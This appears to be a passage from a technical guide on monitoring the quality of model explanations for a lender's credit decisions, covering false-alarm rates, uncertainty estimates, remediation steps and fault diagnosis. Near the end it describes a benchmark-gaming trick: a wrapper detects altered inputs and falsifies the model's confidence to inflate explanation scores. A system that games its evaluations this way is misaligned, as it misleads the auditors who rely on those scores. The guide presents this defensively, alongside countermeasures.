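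The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If a lender runs 20 independent tests a day, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, it will get at least one false alarm on 33% of days. Zafar and colleagues propose an audit rule with this weakness, since it responds to any alarm. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, which makes real changes harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the study's detailed counts are identical with and without it.

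*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a monitor for a model's probability estimates and recommends setting its error rate by how many false alarms the operator can tolerate in the long run. One daily test with a 2% error rate gives about seven false alarms a year. The paper also warns that a monitor that detects change can raise an alarm when things improve, as might happen if the lender doubled the explainer's samples. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, still lists setting thresholds, alert fatigue, and merging several alerts from one failure as open problems.

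### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of explanations are bad. A random sample of 300 contains at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

A bad explanation in the sample raises a correct alarm only if the test detects it. If the test detects 80% of bad explanations, the chance of at least one correct alarm falls to 91%, and the lender needs a sample of 373 to bring it back to 95%.

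Now suppose the lender tests all 10,000 of a day's explanations, with the same 80% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate.

| | Bad explanations | Good explanations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 278 alarms, 80 (29%) are correct. Reviewing them all takes about 70 hours and costs £3,475, or £43 for each bad explanation found. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 60%. The lender would then review about 110 cases, and 55% of the alarms would be correct, but it would miss 40 bad explanations instead of 20.

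The total number of alarms is informative even though most of them are false. With no bad explanations, the lender would expect 200 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of 14 if the errors are independent. A count of 278 is more than five standard deviations higher, so something has almost certainly changed. The sample of 300 would not reveal the change, because it would produce about six alarms on a good day and eight on a bad one. This is a good reason to run low-compute checks on every decision, even when officers can review only a few of the alarms.

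### Estimating whether one explanation can be trusted

A check needs a score for each explanation. Some methods estimate how far an explanation is from the one the explainer would produce with more computation.

Accurate Shapley values take many model calls, so developers sometimes train a network to predict them in one call. This fast explainer is occasionally badly wrong. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) describes two ways to estimate when that happens. The first trains the fast explainer 20 times from different random starts and measures how much the attributions vary. The second trains a separate network to predict the gap between the fast explanation and a slower, sampled one. The user chooses what share of cases should keep the fast explanation, and the method sets the threshold from a calibration set.

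The table gives the average squared difference from carefully computed Shapley values when half of the cases keep the fast explanation.

| Task | All fast explanations | The half with the lowest estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 0.014 | under 0.003 |
| Predicting how widely people share news articles | 0.032 | under 0.025 |
| Classifying Yelp reviews | 0.11 | under 0.07 |
| Detecting toxic text | 0.032 | under 0.007 |

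For the other half, the method computes a sampled explanation and blends it with the fast one. Suppose the fast explainer gives our applicant 2.4, 1.3 and 1.3, and ten sampled orders give 2, 1.2 and 1.8. Their squared errors are 0.24 and 0.18. A blend of 40% fast and 60% sampled gives 2.16, 1.24 and 1.6, with a squared error of 0.10, because the two explanations err in different directions. On two of the four datasets, replacing the fast explanations with sampled ones increased the error, but blending them still reduced it.

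Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure only whether the fast explainer matches a slow one. If the slow explainer queried an old model, the fast one would learn to reproduce that model's explanations, and its estimated uncertainty would be low.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, add a 95% interval to each value from LIME and Kernel SHAP. They computed intervals from 100 altered inputs and checked whether these contained the values from 10,000. They did so 91% to 97% of the time for LIME and 88% to 98% for SHAP, depending on the data. Slack and colleagues also estimate how many more altered inputs an explanation needs:

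G = 4s² / [π̄ (W / 1.96)²] − S

S is the number of altered inputs so far, s² is the average squared error of the fitted formula, π̄ is the average closeness weight, and W is the margin the user will accept on either side of each value.

For the linear formula fitted to all eight possible applicants, every prediction is off by 0.75, so s² is 0.5625. The inputs are weighted equally, so π̄ is 1. With 100 inputs, the margin is about 0.29. The interval around debt's weight of 2 then overlaps the intervals around the other two weights, both 1.5, so the ranking is uncertain. Adding 765 inputs reduces the margin to 0.1, and debt's interval no longer overlaps the other two.

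But the formula fits the model no better than before. A narrow interval shows that the explainer has computed its answer precisely, but that answer can still misstate the model. Slack and colleagues give a second number that measures this mismatch, which more samples cannot reduce to zero. They also caution that a model designed to behave differently on altered inputs could probably still fool their explainers.

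In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to recognise low-quality explanations instead of estimating one source of error. Their system, REX, uses the attributions and measures of their fidelity and stability. When the classifier's score is too low, REX withholds both the prediction and the explanation and passes the case to a person. The operator can set the threshold by how many cases the reviewers can handle, or by the share of bad explanations in the training data. The first option keeps the workload steady but doesn't limit how many bad explanations get through.

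On five datasets, REX ranked good explanations above bad ones with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. These results are partly circular, because an explanation counted as bad if it was in the bottom 10% for fidelity or stability, and REX received those same measurements as inputs. In a test that used people's ratings of explanations for a model that predicts football goals, its AUC was 0.64.

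In that test, the model's own confidence was no better than guessing at predicting the quality of an explanation, with a score of 0.46. On sleep data the score was 0.24, so confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A lender therefore can't save effort by checking only the explanations of uncertain decisions.

REX also learns from plausibility ratings, so it may flag a faithful explanation of a bad model, such as one that rejects people for having long surnames. A person should still review such a case, but engineers shouldn't take the flag as evidence that the explainer is faulty.

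Agreement between models is a weaker guide. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the attributions of several models that make the same prediction and averages their rank correlations. When the average was above 0.7, the explanation had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with that of a held-out model. Below 0.5, the chance was 34.1%, and the paper recommends sending such cases to a person. It describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees.

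Our lender's old and new formulas make identical decisions, but their Shapley values for our applicant, (2, 1.5, 1.5) and (1, 2, 2), have a rank correlation of −1. Each explanation is faithful to its formula, but we would reject both based on this score. The surname explainer would get a 1, because it gives the same ranking for every model. The score helps an auditor check whether the reasons depend on the choice of model, but it doesn't measure fidelity.

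### Responses, from the cheapest to the most disruptive

A failed test needs a response, and the lender should agree on the options before the first alarm. The person responsible for the explanations can work down this list until the problem is under control:

1. Recompute the explanation with more samples. This fixes sampling error. The number needed varies widely: for images of one digit, Slack and colleagues' estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting. If the explanation fails again, the cause is probably something else.
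2. Withhold the explanation. The loan officer should see that no reliable explanation is available, and not a plausible substitute. A lender that must give reasons for a refusal can only delay the notice.
3. Send the case to a person with other evidence. The officer should get the application and the credit file without the failed explanation, which might be persuasive anyway. The officer then makes the decision and records the reasons for it.
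4. Use a simpler model, such as a table of points. This model has to make the decision itself. If it only explains the complex model's refusals, the lender has added another explainer that can be wrong.
5. Suspend the decisions. This is appropriate when many explanations fail or when nobody can tell which ones are affected. Applicants have to wait, so it is expensive.
6. Review past cases, starting from the last test that the explainer passed.

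Some faults call for skipping steps. If the explainer queries an old model, taking more samples makes its results more precise but doesn't correct the wrong reasons. The lender should stop the notices at once and begin the review while engineers fix the fault.

The interval between tests determines how large that review can become. At 10,000 decisions a day, a fault can affect 300,000 explanations before a monthly test finds it, or 70,000 before a weekly one does. The lender has to rerun each case on the model version that made the decision, but a program can do this and send officers only the cases whose reasons have changed. At 200 model calls per explanation, 300,000 cases take 60 million calls, which is slow but far cheaper than having officers read every case.

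### Finding the faulty part

An alarm doesn't show whether the fault is in the explainer, the model or the data. The lender can narrow down the cause by rerunning both the model and the explainer on the fixed set of old applications.

| Model's scores on old cases | Explanations of old cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Changed | The explainer's software, settings or reference input changed |
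| Changed | Changed | The model changed and the explainer followed it |
| Changed | Same | The explainer still queries the old model |
| Same | Same | The live data changed, or the fault was there from the start |

The third row describes our lender's outdated explainer. The fixed set can reveal that the explainer is outdated only if it includes applicants whose scores changed in the update, and our applicant's score did not change.

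When neither the scores nor the explanations have changed, the next step is to compare recent applications with the values that reached the model. Suppose a new form records late payments in days, so someone 30 days late has an L of 30 instead of 1. The model gives absurd scores, and the explainer accounts for them accurately. Engineers need to fix the form's data, since retraining would only fit the model to the error.

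Training a new model on recent data can show whether the old model is out of date. In Ozechi's fraud data, the retrained models' F1 scores fell about as much as the original model's, even for the model trained on the last window. The later transactions therefore seem to have been harder to classify, although a lower fraud rate may explain part of the fall.

An accurate model can still have poor explanations. In the comparison by Pereira and colleagues, sensitivity tended to be worse where a model's F1 score was higher. If a fault has existed since launch, the rerun shows no change, and only a fidelity test with a random control can reveal the fault.

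An overall quality score can hide the information an engineer needs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability index with separate components for different kinds of variation, and also combines them into one number. The lender should keep the separate components for diagnosis.

### When the score becomes a target

If a supplier's payment or a team's launch date depends on a fidelity score, people will look for ways to raise it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A score may be valid for the first systems people test but not for later ones that developers build to maximise it. This can happen without cheating, because a team that tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best score selects partly for quirks of the test.

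Under the lender's new formula, an explainer tuned to comprehensiveness would give our applicant the same two reasons as the outdated notice (debt and the late payment), because the comprehensiveness test scores them higher than the correct reasons.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* demonstrates a more deliberate trick for raising explanation scores. A detector can learn to recognise text with words removed because it looks unlike ordinary text. A program around the model then sets the confidence in the original answer to zero when the detector finds a review with its explanation removed, and to 100% when it finds the explanation alone. Ordinary reviews still go to the original model, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. On movie reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness score of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. It raised the score of random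 words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick.

The best defence is to use separate tests with different weaknesses and hide at least one from the people who tune the system. In the loan example, sufficiency loss exposes the tuned explainer. Realistic replacement values make it harder for a program to detect altered applicants and falsify their scores. When the lender removes an applicant's debt, the result looks exactly like a real applicant without debt, so the program would also falsify scores for real applicants, and the lender could notice the bad decisions.

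A monitor should raise an alarm when explanation scores jump suddenly as well as when they fall, because a high score can be suspicious. One such score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency loss, which cannot exceed 1 when the model's outputs are probabilities. For three explainers on the movie reviews, it was between 0.07 and 0.37 before the trick and between 0.74 and 0.82 after it.

Several tests can miss the same problem, so the lender also needs to test the monitor itself. It can plant explanations it knows are bad, such as equal splits, another applicant's reasons, values from a retired model, or rationales that merely encode the answer. Staff must keep the planted explanations away from real decisions, but the people who handle alarms shouldn't know which ones they are, so that the exercise also tests whether anyone responds.

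If the monitor flags 80 of 100 planted failures, the detection rate for failures like these is probably between 71% and 87%. It may be much lower for kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. The lender should plant the failures in its own data, because detection rates can vary widely between datasets.

Once it has measured both error rates, the lender can estimate the share of bad explanations from the number of alarms:

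share bad = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With 278 alarms from 10,000 explanations, the estimated share of bad explanations is (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 1%, which is the true share in the example. The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate had risen to 2.5%, the same 278 alarms would mean only about 0.4% of explanations were bad. The lender therefore has to keep measuring the false-alarm rate on explanations it knows are good.
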